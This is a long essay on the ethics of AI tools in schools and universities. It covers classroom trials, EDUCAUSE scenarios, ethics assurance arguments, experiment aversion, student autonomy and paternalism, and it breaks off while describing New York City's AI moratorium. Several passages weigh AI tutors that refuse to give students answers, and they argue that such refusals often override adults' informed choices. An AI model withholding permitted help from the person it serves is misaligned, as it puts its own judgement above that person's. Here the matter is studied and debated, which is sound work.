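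A rule against leaving anyone worse off is too strict for a school, because almost any change in teaching does that. A new textbook might suit most of a class and confuse two pupils. A more workable rule would forbid serious losses that the school could avoid. It is also debatable whether the school causes the loss, since the pupils themselves decide to outsource their work. However, the school gave them the tool and could foresee how some would use it.

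Restricting the chatbot may avoid the conflict. Suppose a version limited to hints gives the tutoring pupils only half the gain, 0.1 SD, but does no harm to the others. Its average effect is 0.1*p*, which at 80 per cent is 0.08 SD, the same as the unrestricted version. Below that share, the restricted version has the better average and harms nobody, so it is the better choice on both views. At 90 per cent, the unrestricted version averages 0.14 SD against 0.09, and the two views disagree again. A school that doesn't know how its pupils will behave should probably choose the restricted version, because the average gain it might miss is small.

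### A writing course with an AI feedback tool

A scenario in EDUCAUSE's *AI Ethical Guidelines* describes an undergraduate writing course with over 250 students a semester, led by one faculty member with 10 teaching assistants. Students had complained that the assistants graded inconsistently, and the assistants found that grading took too long. The university has just licensed a tool that gives students feedback while they write. Most students like the feedback and find it useful, but some feel it penalises their own voice. The assistants save a lot of time and think practice has become more consistent. The instructor worries that everyone is relying on the tool too much, and that students are learning how to get good feedback from it instead of how to write.

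EDUCAUSE recommends that universities form committees to analyse risks and benefits. It lists questions for this case, such as whether the tool promotes a single standard kind of English, but does not answer them.

A committee following the steps would begin with the students, the assistants and the instructor, then add the lecturers who will later expect these students to be able to write. It should compare the tool with the old system of slow, uneven grading, and also with having the assistants grade a few sample essays together and agree on a standard. That might fix much of the inconsistency without any software.

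The value of the time a grading tool saves depends on how that time is used. If 250 students each write four essays and a teaching assistant spends 20 minutes on each essay, grading takes about 333 hours a semester. A tool that halved this would save about 167 hours. Students benefit if the assistants spend those hours discussing drafts with them. If the university hires fewer assistants instead, the university gets the benefit and students lose some of their contact with teachers.

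The committee would also need an essay that students write under supervision without the tool, because neither the students' satisfaction nor better final essays would measure learning.

More consistent grading isn't always fairer. An unusually harsh assistant marks down about 25 students, who are assigned to that assistant mostly by chance. A tool that penalises an unfamiliar style does so in every section, so a student who writes that way can't avoid the penalty by switching sections. Some of the harm would be hard to undo. A low grade may stay on the student's record, and the university could struggle to return to human feedback if it had already let half the assistants go.

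The evidence in the scenario supports a restricted trial. Students could choose whether to get the tool's comments on their drafts, while the assistants continued to give every grade. To test the tool's effect on learning, the university could offer it to a random half of the students and then compare all the students' supervised essays. With 250 students, the trial would reliably detect only effects of about 0.35 SD or more. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD would take nearly 800 students, or just over three semesters' intake, though adjusting for earlier marks could reduce that number. Finding no significant difference after one semester would therefore not show that the tool was harmless.

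### The ethics assurance argument pattern

A committee also needs to record its reasons in a form that other people can challenge. Safety engineers do this with an assurance case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system such as an aircraft will be acceptably safe in its intended use. Britain's offshore oil industry adopted these cases after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from safety to ethics in general.

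The pattern from Porter and colleagues is a template for arguing that a particular use of a system, in a particular setting, is ethically acceptable, which they define as meaning that the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. The argument divides into smaller claims, each with its own evidence. Under beneficence, the developer or operator names each group that should benefit, then gives evidence of how likely each benefit is and how much it matters to that group. Someone must also keep checking that the benefit continues. The pattern treats harms in a similar way under non-maleficence, and a third part covers autonomy, including whether people can give informed consent and stop the system. Transparency supports all of these claims by making the evidence available. On trade-offs, Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's statement that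 "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

The results go into three tables, which they call matrices. For the writing course, a combined version might look like this.

| Group | Benefit | Remaining risk | Constraint on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most students | Quick comments on drafts | Learning less about writing | Having to use the tool if the course requires it |
| Students with an unusual style | Little, if the comments are wrong for them | Lower grades | Pressure to write in a standard way |
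| Teaching assistants | Time saved | Fewer posts | Having to defend comments they did not write |

Trade-offs fall under the principle of justice, which has priority in the pattern. No group may bear only risk, and a group that bears risk for very little benefit must get more benefit or some compensation. The university would therefore have to help the students with an unusual style, perhaps by offering them an assistant's comments instead. Porter and colleagues assume that the university should not deploy the system if it cannot remove such an imbalance. If it can, it must then check that the tool does not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and representatives of those affected discuss the remaining distribution of benefits and risks and adjust it until everyone can endorse it without an unpalatable compromise. An independent person, such as an ethicist, helps stop the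 most powerful party from dominating.

The verdict can depend on how finely the groups are divided. In the invented school with 80 per cent tutoring, pupils as a whole benefit on average. If the school counts the pupils who outsource as a separate group, that group bears a loss and gains no learning, so the chatbot fails unless their extra free time counts as a benefit. The school can't know in advance who these pupils will be, but it knows there will be some. A vendor that reports only combined results for all pupils leaves out the most important row of the matrix, the one for pupils who outsource.

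Porter and colleagues illustrated their pattern with an imaginary robo-taxi service and left real cases for later work. They acknowledge that there is no settled way to measure many of the benefits and harms the pattern covers, and they warn against using it as a checklist. Their method makes a bad argument easier to spot, but a university can still complete every part of it with weak evidence.

### The line between research and practice

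Running a trial may bring the university under rules that it could avoid by simply adopting the tool. US regulations, quoted in *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023), define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". If the writing instructor gives the tool to half the students and plans to publish the results, the university's ethics board may have to review the study. If the instructor gives it to all of them and measures nothing, that is probably just teaching, even though twice as many students are exposed to any risk from the tool.

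The boundary is less sharp than this suggests. The regulations exempt much research on normal educational practices from full review if it is unlikely to harm students' opportunity to learn required content. In medicine, according to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*, small changes to usual care may count as quality improvement, and randomising people does not necessarily turn an evaluation into research. A university that compared two versions of a tool only to decide which one to keep might make the same argument.

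*The Belmont Report* records that Congress asked the commissioners to consider the boundary between research and practice. The report defines practice as requiring a reasonable expectation of success, and a school that buys an untested chatbot because its rivals have one doesn't clearly meet that definition. The school isn't doing research either, because it isn't trying to find anything out, so it gets less scrutiny than a school that checks whether the chatbot works.

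There are still good reasons to review research. Researchers want both results and good outcomes for their participants, and these aims can conflict. McKee points out that commercial interests can add to the conflict when companies run the studies. AI researchers also have a poor record of reporting review. McKee used a language model to examine papers from two major AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Of the papers that collected data from people, only about 26 per cent reported independent ethical review.

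A school could solve part of the problem by reviewing tools according to their risk, whether or not anyone plans to study them. US research rules already define minimal risk as no more than people meet in daily life or routine examinations. By this standard, a trial of two fonts in a reading app would need very little review, while a program that gives final grades would need a lot, even if the school adopted it everywhere without a trial.

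### Equipoise

A trial gives some people one option and others another, so it needs a justification for not giving everyone the better one. The usual justification is equipoise, or real uncertainty about which option is better. If a school already knows that one tool teaches less, it should not assign half its pupils to that tool for a trial.

Individual teachers may feel certain even when teachers as a whole are not. *Is equipoise a useful concept to justify randomised controlled trials* describes how researchers in Pakistan surveyed 75 clinicians about a trial of a talking therapy for young people at risk of self-harm, to find out whether they were uncertain enough as a group to justify the trial despite their personal preferences. A school could poll its teachers in the same way. It should also read the existing trials, since teachers can be evenly divided over a question that researchers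 have already settled.

After the Turkish trial, for example, it would be hard to justify another trial that gave half a mathematics class the same unrestricted chatbot for practice. A trial of a new tutor that gives only hints would be easier to justify, because the evidence on such tutors is mixed.

Equipoise about a tool's average effect can also conceal a known harm to some pupils. The head of the invented school may not know whether 60 or 80 per cent of pupils will use the chatbot as a tutor, so she is uncertain whether it will help overall. But she knows that pupils who outsource their work to it will be worse off. She could still run a trial, but she should limit the harm, perhaps by watching for homework finished suspiciously quickly and deciding in advance when the school would stop the trial.

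Telling people about the uncertainty may make them less willing to take part. *Study design factors influencing patients' willingness to participate in clinical research* reports that patients were less willing to join a study when researchers expressed equipoise, meaning uncertainty about which treatment is better. The paper suggests that the patients misunderstood why a study needs this uncertainty. A parent might similarly hear "we don't know which tool is better" as an admission that the school is incompetent.

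### Objections to comparing two acceptable policies

The publisher Pearson Education was publicly criticized after randomly assigning schools to three versions of its mathematics and computer science software. Two versions displayed encouraging messages and the third did not. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, point out that the company's earlier software had no such messages and nobody seems to have complained. They doubt that anyone would have complained if Pearson had given the messages to everyone. Yet the students without messages attempted more problems, so Pearson could easily have adopted a worse version if it had relied on intuition.

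Meyer and colleagues tested this reaction in 16 studies with 5,873 people, covering nine subjects from health care to poverty. Each participant read about a decision-maker who either gave everyone policy A, gave everyone policy B, or ran a randomised experiment to compare them. Participants then rated the decision from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). In the first study, a hospital director wanted to prevent infections by printing safety precautions on doctors' badges or on posters.

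| Scenario | Policy A | Policy B | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital safety | 3.93 | 4.35 | 2.74 |
| Teachers' well-being | 4.04 | 3.64 | 3.34 |
| Basic income | 3.73 | 3.75 | 3.64 |

People rated the experiment significantly lower in eight of the nine subjects, all except basic income. Health-care staff reacted much as the public did. The researchers analysed written comments from four of their own experiments, and 18 per cent of those who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked for consent or given notice. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who read about a policy made this complaint, although the policy also affected people without their consent. Some people also assumed that experts already knew, or ought to know, what worked.

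Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argued that experiments' low ratings could come from dislike of the policies being tested. If 30 per cent of people cannot eat dairy and another 30 per cent cannot eat peanuts, each dessert is unacceptable to 30 per cent, but an experiment with both is unacceptable to 60 per cent, even if nobody objects to experiments. They reanalysed seven scenarios by estimating how people would rate the policy they liked less, and found that the experiments were rated no lower than that policy (3.48 against 3.44). They also thought the hospital scenario was unfair, because only the director who ran the experiment appeared to know of two safety measures and withhold one.

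Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, answered the statistical objection by having each of 1,955 people rate two policies and an experiment comparing them. In four of five scenarios, people rated the experiment lower on average than the policy they liked less. However, while 44 per cent ranked the experiment worst of the three options, 37 per cent ranked it best.

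Later results depend heavily on the scenario. For *Aversion to pragmatic randomised controlled trials*, Vogt, Heck and colleagues surveyed 2,149 clinicians and 2,909 members of the public during the Covid-19 pandemic. Depending on the scenario and the group, 28 to 57 per cent rated an experiment comparing two options below the option they liked less, while 6 to 35 per cent rated it above the one they liked more. Respondents showed no significant aversion to an experiment on rules for reopening schools, the scenario closest to education.

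According to Aarhus University's *Researchers dismantle research bomb*, Mazar, Elbæk and Mitkidis ran seven studies and found experiment aversion only in the one that copied the original exactly. The other six changed the wording and together drew participants from several Western countries. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) replied in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that these six studies changed too many things at once to show which change mattered, and that some of the studies' measures did show aversion.

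People who disapprove of an experiment may still choose one. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, asked Germans about two ways to encourage poor households to replace inefficient refrigerators. Of those asked for a moral judgement, 39 per cent picked an experiment as the most appropriate option, but 61 per cent of those asked what they would do chose it. When the choice could determine what happened to 200 real households, 72 per cent of another group of the public chose the experiment, as did 67 per cent of 75 policy-makers and welfare staff. Participants in these last two groups might later earn money by predicting the results, so they had a reason to want better information, and parents and teachers would not have that reason.

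A head teacher should therefore expect some parents, but not necessarily most, to object to a trial. Their objections can be sound. Meyer and colleagues accept that people may reasonably want to consent before anyone imposes an untested policy on them, and pupils have less power than most people to refuse. In a talk, Meyer (2019) argued that schools and other organisations with captive audiences often have an ethical obligation to experiment to learn what their policies do.

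Heck and colleagues suggest presenting a trial as a better alternative to applying an untested policy to everyone. If a school would otherwise give a chatbot to every pupil in September, the head can truthfully tell parents that, with a trial, fewer children will use it until the school knows whether it helps.

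## Autonomy: when a student's choice conflicts with the student's good

Suppose a lecturer tells a first-year undergraduate that she would learn more chemistry if she stopped having a chatbot do her practice problems. She replies that she knows this and would rather have her evenings free. If the university then blocks the chatbot for her own good, it acts paternalistically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for paternalism: someone interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, does so without her consent, and does so only because they believe it will make her better off. Blocking chatbots during exams to prevent cheating would not be paternalistic, even if it also benefited her, because the university would be acting for a different reason.

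Soft paternalism protects people whose choice is uninformed or not fully voluntary. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and the people nearby cannot warn him because they do not speak his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, then let him cross if he knows and still wants to. Hard paternalism overrides an informed choice, so a hard paternalist might stop him anyway.

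Many students who copy from chatbots do not know that it harms their learning. In the Turkish trial, pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in the exam and did not realise that they had learned less. Other students know the facts but are in no state to choose. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, defines soft paternalism in terms of choices that are not "substantially voluntary". These might include the choice of a student who panics at three in the morning and asks for a finished essay that is due at nine. A soft paternalist could justify interrupting both kinds of student. The undergraduate who wants her evenings free is neither ignorant nor panicking, so only a hard paternalist could justify blocking her chatbot.

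### Choosing at eight, sixteen and twenty

Mill thought that anyone who interferes with an adult of sound mind bears the burden of proof, but that when someone interferes with a child, the burden falls on those who object.

An eight-year-old who hates spelling cannot judge what it would be like to be an adult who cannot spell, so her parents and teachers decide for her. Almost all their decisions about her schooling would be paternalistic if they made them for an adult. Her opinion still matters somewhat. In the United States, for example, researchers who study children normally need a parent's permission and the agreement, or assent, of any child old enough to give it.

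A sixteen-year-old pupil can often understand what she loses by copying her homework if somebody explains it, though she may understand it less well the night before the homework is due. In the English case *Gillick* (1985), the House of Lords held that a child under 16 can consent to medical treatment if she understands enough about what it involves. A teacher could likewise ask the pupil what she would lose by having AI write her practice essays, and give her more freedom if she answers well.

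An adult undergraduate makes her own decisions about how to study. The university can still set the terms of its degree, since other people use the degree to judge what she can do, and she agreed to those terms when she enrolled.

The law on consent mostly concerns data. In the United States, an online service needs a parent's consent before it collects personal information from a child under 13, although regulators have let schools consent for parents when the service uses the information only for education. In the European Union, where a service relies on consent, a child can give it herself at 16, or as young as 13 if her country has lowered the limit. American students gain control of their education records at 18, or earlier if they start university. These rules don't determine whether a tutoring program should give a sixteen-year-old an answer when she asks for it. A parent who signs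 a form letting the program store his daughter's work is not also agreeing to how it teaches her.

### A tutor that gives only hints

A pupil has to solve 3*x* + 7 = 22 and types "just tell me the answer". An ordinary chatbot replies that *x* = 5. A tutor that gives only hints asks her what she could do to both sides to get rid of the 7. If she subtracts 7 from both sides and gets 3*x* = 15, the tutor asks what to do about the 3.

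ChatGPT has had a setting that works roughly like this since July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a mode that uses questions, hints and quizzes suited to the student's level instead of giving the answer. The company built it by writing instructions for its existing model with help from teachers and other specialists, and warned that this would cause some inconsistent behaviour and mistakes. It designed the mode with college students in mind, and users could turn it on or off mid-conversation. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning*, the chatbot might refuse to give a direct answer until the student showed that she understood. Anthropic and Google added similar learning modes to Claude and Gemini the same year.

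Teenagers using ChatGPT now have less choice. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* announced a version of the chatbot for users who say they are 13 to 17 or whom the company's system estimates to be under 18. When a teenager seems to be trying to shortcut an assignment, a "responsible homework reminder" can redirect them to study mode. Teenagers or their parents can also set Study Hours, during which study mode is on by default. Adults whom the system mistakes for teenagers must verify their age to have the protections removed, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026). TechRadar's opinion article *ChatGPT refusing to do teenagers’ homework is exactly how AI should behave* welcomed the reminders and predicted that they would annoy teenagers.

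Refusing to give a student an answer may not restrict her liberty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a father who distrusts one child's judgement about money, so he leaves her share to her sibling to spend on her behalf. She had no legal claim to the money, so he does not seem to have interfered with her freedom. A student usually has no claim to the answer either, and an AI tutor that gives only hints takes nothing from her if she can open another chatbot. If her school also blocks every other chatbot, it does restrict her. A tutor that pretended not to know the answer would also restrict her, because lying is one of the clearest ways to interfere with someone's autonomy.

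The off switch matters because many students want the answer. *AI is changing how students learn — or avoid learning* (Medzerian, 2025) reports a University of Southern California study in which most students used AI to shortcut their assignments unless their professors guided them towards more thoughtful use. If that is typical, a mode that students have to choose will probably attract those who least need it. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* gave an early account of how teenagers were using the new learning tools, though use alone is not evidence of learning.

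### When withholding the answer is justified

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on beneficence lists four conditions that nearly everyone accepts as a minimum for justified paternalism. We can apply them to a 16-year-old student whose school gives her an AI tutor that gives only hints and has no off switch.

Overriding a student's choice for her own good is justified only if she risks a substantial harm, or the loss of a substantial benefit, that someone can prevent. Copying the answer to one equation does not put her at that kind of risk, but copying her algebra for a whole term probably does. The school therefore has a better case for a general rule about practice than for refusing any single request for an answer.

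The restriction must also be likely to work, and the evidence for that is mixed. The hint-giving tutor in the Turkish trial avoided the harm that the ordinary chatbot did, but its users learned no more than pupils with textbooks. Liu, Sweet and colleagues found in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor* that access to a tutor built into university courses lowered final grades by an estimated 0.37 SD among sections of the same course. The school has fairly good reason to think that hints are safer than answers, but much weaker reason to think that they teach more than no AI at all.

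The benefits of giving a student hints instead of the answer must outweigh the risks, one of which is that she gives up. A hint about dividing both sides of an equation by 3 is useless to a student who never understood division, and after five such hints in a row she may stop working or find a chatbot that will give her the answer.

Finally, the school must use the least restrictive method that works. The tutor could require one honest attempt, then give a hint, then show the full solution and set a similar problem for her to do alone. She would still get most of the practice and wouldn't be left stuck. For an undergraduate, it would usually be enough to explain what she is likely to lose by copying and to provide a mode that she can turn off.

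The four conditions are only a minimum. According to the encyclopedia, paternalism becomes easier to justify as the benefit grows and the person's interest in deciding for herself shrinks. This explains why the same refusal can be right for an eight-year-old and insulting to a doctoral student who has asked for a formula she has used many times.

### Future autonomy and present aims

The most attractive argument for such limits appeals to autonomy itself. Mill argued that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because doing so would end their freedom to choose. By the same reasoning, a school may restrict a pupil's choices now so that she has more later. For example, a pupil who doesn't learn algebra at fourteen will find it hard to choose engineering at eighteen. The philosopher Joel Feinberg wrote that a child has a right to an open future, which adults hold in trust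 until she can use it.

This argument could justify too much compulsory practice. Latin, the violin and competitive swimming all open futures that are hard to enter late, and a child has time for only a few of them. An hour of compulsory practice keeps one option open but takes time she might have spent on another. The argument is strongest for skills that almost any adult life needs, such as reading, basic mathematics and judging whether a claim is true. It is much weaker for extra practice in a single subject, such as a fourth chemistry worksheet in one week.

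Restrictions can also leave a pupil without practice at choosing. Kraai, who directs innovation at a school for boys in grades four to nine, compares AI to playground equipment in *What Playgrounds Can Teach Us About AI in Schools*. He distinguishes hazards, which children cannot be expected to recognise or handle, from risks, which they can learn to manage by making judgements. He thinks students need to develop judgement about AI while parents and teachers are still there to help. He also notes that a seventh grader who does not use a chatbot this year will almost certainly get another chance. His article is a teacher's reflection and offers no data, but both points seem right, and together they favour loosening limits gradually. A pupil whose AI tutor refuses to give her any answers until she is eighteen will have to learn restraint at university, without supervision.

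The opposing argument is that the student has aims of her own. Suppose a nursing student taking a compulsory statistics course asks a chatbot for the answers to some ungraded practice questions. She would like to understand statistics, but she would rather spend the evening with her small son. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects people's mistakes about how to reach their own ends, from strong paternalism, which corrects the ends themselves. A weak paternalist has a reason to step in if the student wants to pass the exam and wrongly believes that reading the answers will prepare her for it. If she accepts a lower mark so that she can spend the evening with her son, only a strong paternalist has a reason to step in.

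The encyclopedia's entry on beneficence cautions against assuming that a student values learning more than she admits, because what an informed and competent person chooses is generally the best evidence of what she values. But a person's choices can conflict. A student who copies at midnight and regrets it every morning has given evidence both ways. She could settle the matter herself by deciding in the morning what the chatbot may do for her that night.

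### Help that fits a person's own plan

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) try to specify when an AI system benefits someone and when it overrides her. They build on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are actually able to do and be.

In their model, a person turns resources *x* into a way of living *b* by using them in a certain way *f*. What she can achieve also depends on her own characteristics *c* and on the society she lives in, *s*:

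*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

A chatbot is a resource. A student who can read and already knows some algebra can use it to understand physics, while one who cannot read gets much less from it. A person's freedom consists of all the ways of living she could reach.

London and Heidari hold that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of certain basic capabilities, and to the freedom to pursue their own life plan as long as they leave other people's basic entitlements intact. For the capabilities, they use Nussbaum's list of ten, which includes bodily health, practical reason, and "senses, imagination and thought". They represent a person's life plan by how well each way of living serves each of that person's considered goals. They do not add the goals into a single score, since some people think that goals cannot be traded off on one scale.

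The nursing student's evening gives a simplified example, with scores out of 10.

| Option | Understanding statistics | Time with her son |
|---|---|---|
| Work alone | 8 | 2 |
| Work with hints | 7 | 5 |
| Copy the answers | 1 | 8 |
| Search forums for the answers | 1 | 4 |

Searching forums is a poor choice whatever she cares about most, because copying is just as good for one goal and better for the other. Each of the remaining options is best on some view of what matters, so under the model the choice is hers. London and Heidari hold that nobody may take away one of these options unless something at least as good for every goal remains. If the university made copying impossible, it would wrong her, because no remaining option would score 8 for time with her son. Offering her hints as well would not take any option away.

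The model also separates trivial benefits from meaningful ones. A new feature that a student enjoys but that advances none of her considered goals is only a weak benefit. To benefit her meaningfully, a system has to improve her basic capabilities or her ability to pursue her life plan, which many products would not do.

London and Heidari illustrate justified paternalism with two friends talking on a subway platform. One of them, distracted, steps onto a downtown train although he wants to go uptown, and the other pulls him off. She is justified because four things are true:

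- she knows what he would choose if he were thinking clearly;
- he is missing a fact that would change his choice;
- there is no time to tell him;
- the burden of being pulled off a train is no worse than the risk of ending up in the wrong place.

Paternalism is unjustified if any of these conditions fails. When a chatbot refuses an adult's request, the third condition nearly always fails, because the chatbot has plenty of time to tell her that copying may lower her exam mark. The first often fails too, because a request that looks like a shortcut may come from a parent checking his son's homework, or from a student who has finished the problem and wants to know whether she got it right. London and Heidari warn that a system's estimate of someone's values is likely to be wrong, and they advise designers to avoid paternalism wherever possible.

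They do accept restrictions that people place on themselves. Their example is software that someone installs before going out drinking, to stop herself from sending messages she would regret. A teenager who sets her own Study Hours is also restricting herself. If her father sets them, the restriction needs a different justification.

### Learners whose plans are still forming

London and Heidari limit their model to competent adults at a single moment and treat a person's characteristics and values as fixed, although education is meant to change both. They note that someone who practises a second language gradually gains the ability to read it, but they leave such changes out of the model. One evening of copying may barely affect what a pupil can do the next day, but three hundred could rule out whole careers for her. The model cannot account for that loss because it compares only the options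 she has on a given day.

Values are a harder problem. For adults who can no longer decide for themselves, London and Heidari endorse the usual rule that a proxy should choose what the patient would have chosen, given the values she had expressed. An eight-year-old may have strong views about spelling, but has no considered life plan for a proxy to follow.

Suppose a girl dislikes writing. Her parents might ask instead what she will want when she grows up, but that depends partly on what they do now. If her school makes her practise without AI, she may become a journalist and be grateful. If it lets her spend the time on football, she may become a coach and be grateful for that. She would approve of her upbringing either way, so her approval doesn't show which upbringing was better.

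The basic capabilities are a firmer basis for requirements, because they do not depend on any particular plan. A child who cannot read or reason about numbers will struggle with almost any life she later chooses, so a school can insist that she learn both. But London and Heidari do not say how much of each capability a person needs. Their account can support teaching every child to read, but it does not settle whether a sixteen-year-old who plans to be a dancer must balance chemical equations unaided. By that age her plan deserves some weight, and a school could reasonably be stricter about reading and arithmetic than about the subjects she intends to drop.

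### Students who refuse AI

Some students want less AI than their teachers offer. To respect autonomy, EDUCAUSE recommends clear consent, ways to opt out, and "non-AI-influenced pathways" for students who resist having AI in their education. It also wants lecturers to choose whether and how they use AI in teaching, so a lecturer's decision to use AI can conflict with a student's right to refuse it.

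In one EDUCAUSE scenario, some lecturers have begun to use generative AI to help with grading because it is faster and more consistent. Students may want to opt out, either because they think the marks are unfair or because the AI company might store their essays or train its models on them. If some do opt out, the lecturer still has to apply the same standards across the class. EDUCAUSE leaves open whether students should have a right to opt out, under what conditions, and whether the lecturer, the student or the institution decides.

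Much of the difficulty is practical. If 20 students on a large writing course opted out of machine grading, each wrote four essays and each essay took 20 minutes to grade, the teaching assistants would have about 27 more hours of work a semester, which most departments could manage. But if the machine's marks were three points higher than the assistants' for the same work, the 20 students would unfairly lose three points for protecting their privacy. The assistants could check for this by grading a random sample of the other essays without seeing the machine's marks, then adjusting for any difference. Students should also have to choose before they see any marks. Otherwise, those with low marks would opt out to seek better ones instead of appealing.

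The students' reasons matter too. If they object to a company keeping their essays, the university may be able to forbid this in its contract, and then nobody needs to opt out for that reason. If they object to a machine judging their work, only a human grader will satisfy them. In a course about using AI, a student who refuses to use it is like a biology student who refuses to use a microscope, and the department can fairly tell her to take another course.

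An opt-out is worth little if refusing means losing help. Suppose a university introduces a system that studies students' records and identifies students for advisers to contact. If a student who declines can still book an appointment, as she could before, the university has added to her options. If it has cut advisers and now offers appointments only to students in the system, she must hand over her data or lose support she used to have. London and Heidari define coercion as getting people to accept an option by threatening to make them worse off, without any right to do so. A university has some right to reorganise its advising, so this may not be coercion, but the student's agreement is poor evidence that she wants the system.

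Similarly, European data protection law does not count consent as free if a person cannot refuse without suffering for it. In 2019 the Swedish data protection authority fined the municipality of Skellefteå 200,000 kronor because one of its schools had used facial recognition for about three weeks to record the attendance of 22 pupils. The school had obtained consent, but the authority held that the pupils depended on the school too much for that consent to be valid. A school in this position needs a justification that does not rely on consent.

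Beneficence gives the university a further reason to keep a human alternative. A student who refuses an AI adviser may be about to fail, and the university still owes her help, just as a doctor still owes care to a patient who has refused a transfusion.

### How students rank their concerns

Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, studied students' reactions to systems that watch them work and step in when they seem to struggle. They recruited students at Australian universities through an online research platform and, after excluding nine based on an attention check, had a sample of 132 adults. Each participant watched six short videos of imagined systems and rated them on a five-point scale. Two videos didn't mention sensing. In the other four, AI either tracked a student's gaze to judge her attention or read her face to judge her emotions. The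 system then either showed a hint on her screen or called a teacher over.

Students disliked being monitored. Average agreement that the system would make learning easier fell from 3.60 to 2.56 once the videos disclosed the sensing, and anxiety rose from 3.03 to 4.22. Whether the AI monitored their eyes or their faces made no significant difference. One student threatened to come to class in a mask and sunglasses, and another, who is autistic, expected the system to misread their unusual expressions. Students always saw the videos without sensing first, so boredom or the order could explain some of the drop, though probably not all of such a large change.

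The students also preferred hints to teachers. In the videos without sensing, anxiety averaged 2.22 when the system gave a hint and 3.84 when it called a teacher. Many students feared embarrassment in front of their classmates or wanted to decide for themselves when to get help. This only partly supports hint-only tutors, because the students compared a hint with a visit from a teacher, and nobody had refused them an answer.

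Han and colleagues then showed each student 15 pairs of concerns about such systems and asked which of the two worried them more.

| Concern | Times chosen | Share of its comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: having no choice about whether and how the technology is used | 515 | 78% |
| Privacy: not controlling their private information | 462 | 70% |
| Transparency: not knowing how it evaluates them | 269 | 41% |
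| Beneficence: it does not help them learn effectively | 261 | 40% |
| Accuracy: it misjudges when they need help | 248 | 38% |
| Fairness: it does not treat students equally | 240 | 36% |

The shares rest on the assumption that each concern appeared in 660 comparisons, five for each student. The published counts add up to 1,995, which is 15 more than the number of comparisons. This discrepancy is too small to affect the two leading concerns, but it is as large as some of the gaps among the other four.

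The researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each concern a strength and estimates the chance that one beats another as its strength divided by the sum of the two. Autonomy had a strength of 0.39 and beneficence 0.09, so the estimated chance that a student picks autonomy over beneficence is about 81 per cent (0.39 / 0.48). Han and colleagues concluded from the 0.39 that no single concern completely overshadows the others. That understates the result, because the six strengths add up to 1 and even a dominant concern could have a strength well below 1.

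The students were ranking their concerns about one unpopular kind of technology, just after watching four videos of it, so the ranking does not show that they care more about freedom than about learning. It makes sense to worry first about being unable to turn a system off, because a student who can turn off a useless system has little to fear from it. Students might rank the same concerns differently for a chatbot they had chosen themselves, and a survey of adults does not show what an eight-year-old would want or should have.

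Han and colleagues suggest that a system first ask the student privately whether she would like a tip, and then whether she would like her teacher to know. Teachers could see how many students in the class seem confused, but not their names. This would respect most of what the students asked for, but some of those who decline will be the ones in the most trouble. A lecturer teaching adults can repeat the offer and then has to accept the answer, whereas a teacher who notices that a sixteen-year-old has failed three quizzes in a row can sit down with her after class and ask what is wrong.

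## Access: when protecting students also withholds help

A student can choose to give up an AI tutor's help, but a school district that blocks the tutor makes that choice for all its pupils, including those who had the most to gain. Suppose a boy in a sixth-grade class has a chatbot write his book reports, while a girl who arrived from Ecuador in October uses the same chatbot to explain her science worksheets in Spanish. If the school blocks the chatbot to make him write his own reports, it also leaves her guessing what the worksheets mean.

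Beneficence requires the school to consider both the harm it prevents and the help it withholds, so people on either side can appeal to it. The two children also differ in what help they would have without the chatbot. The boy's parents could talk him through a book, but the girl would have no help if nobody in her home reads English and her school has no Spanish-speaking aide. A tool that does harm on average may still be worth having for a pupil in her position.

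### New York City's moratorium

New York City has the largest school system in the United States. On 2 September 2026, just before the school year began, Mayor Zohran Mamdani and schools chancellor Kamar Samuels suspended pupils' use of generative AI through eighth grade, when most pupils are 13 or 14. According to *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026), the suspension lasts one year and affects nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of the total. It covers all software in which pupils themselves use generative AI. The city also banned companion chatbots, which act as a friend or partner, in every grade.

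All high-school pupils will have two 45-minute lessons a year on AI and its risks. Up to 50,000 of them, in no more than five classes per school, may also use approved programs under a teacher's supervision.

| Program | What pupils do with it | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quill | Close reading and using evidence, in English | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Mathematics with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes a week |
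| Brisk Teaching | Practice on texts or videos the teacher chose | 10 to 20 minutes, once or twice a week |
| Playlab | Particular assignments, including checking AI's output for bias | Two assignments per marking period |
| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Semester-long projects on community problems | One period a week |

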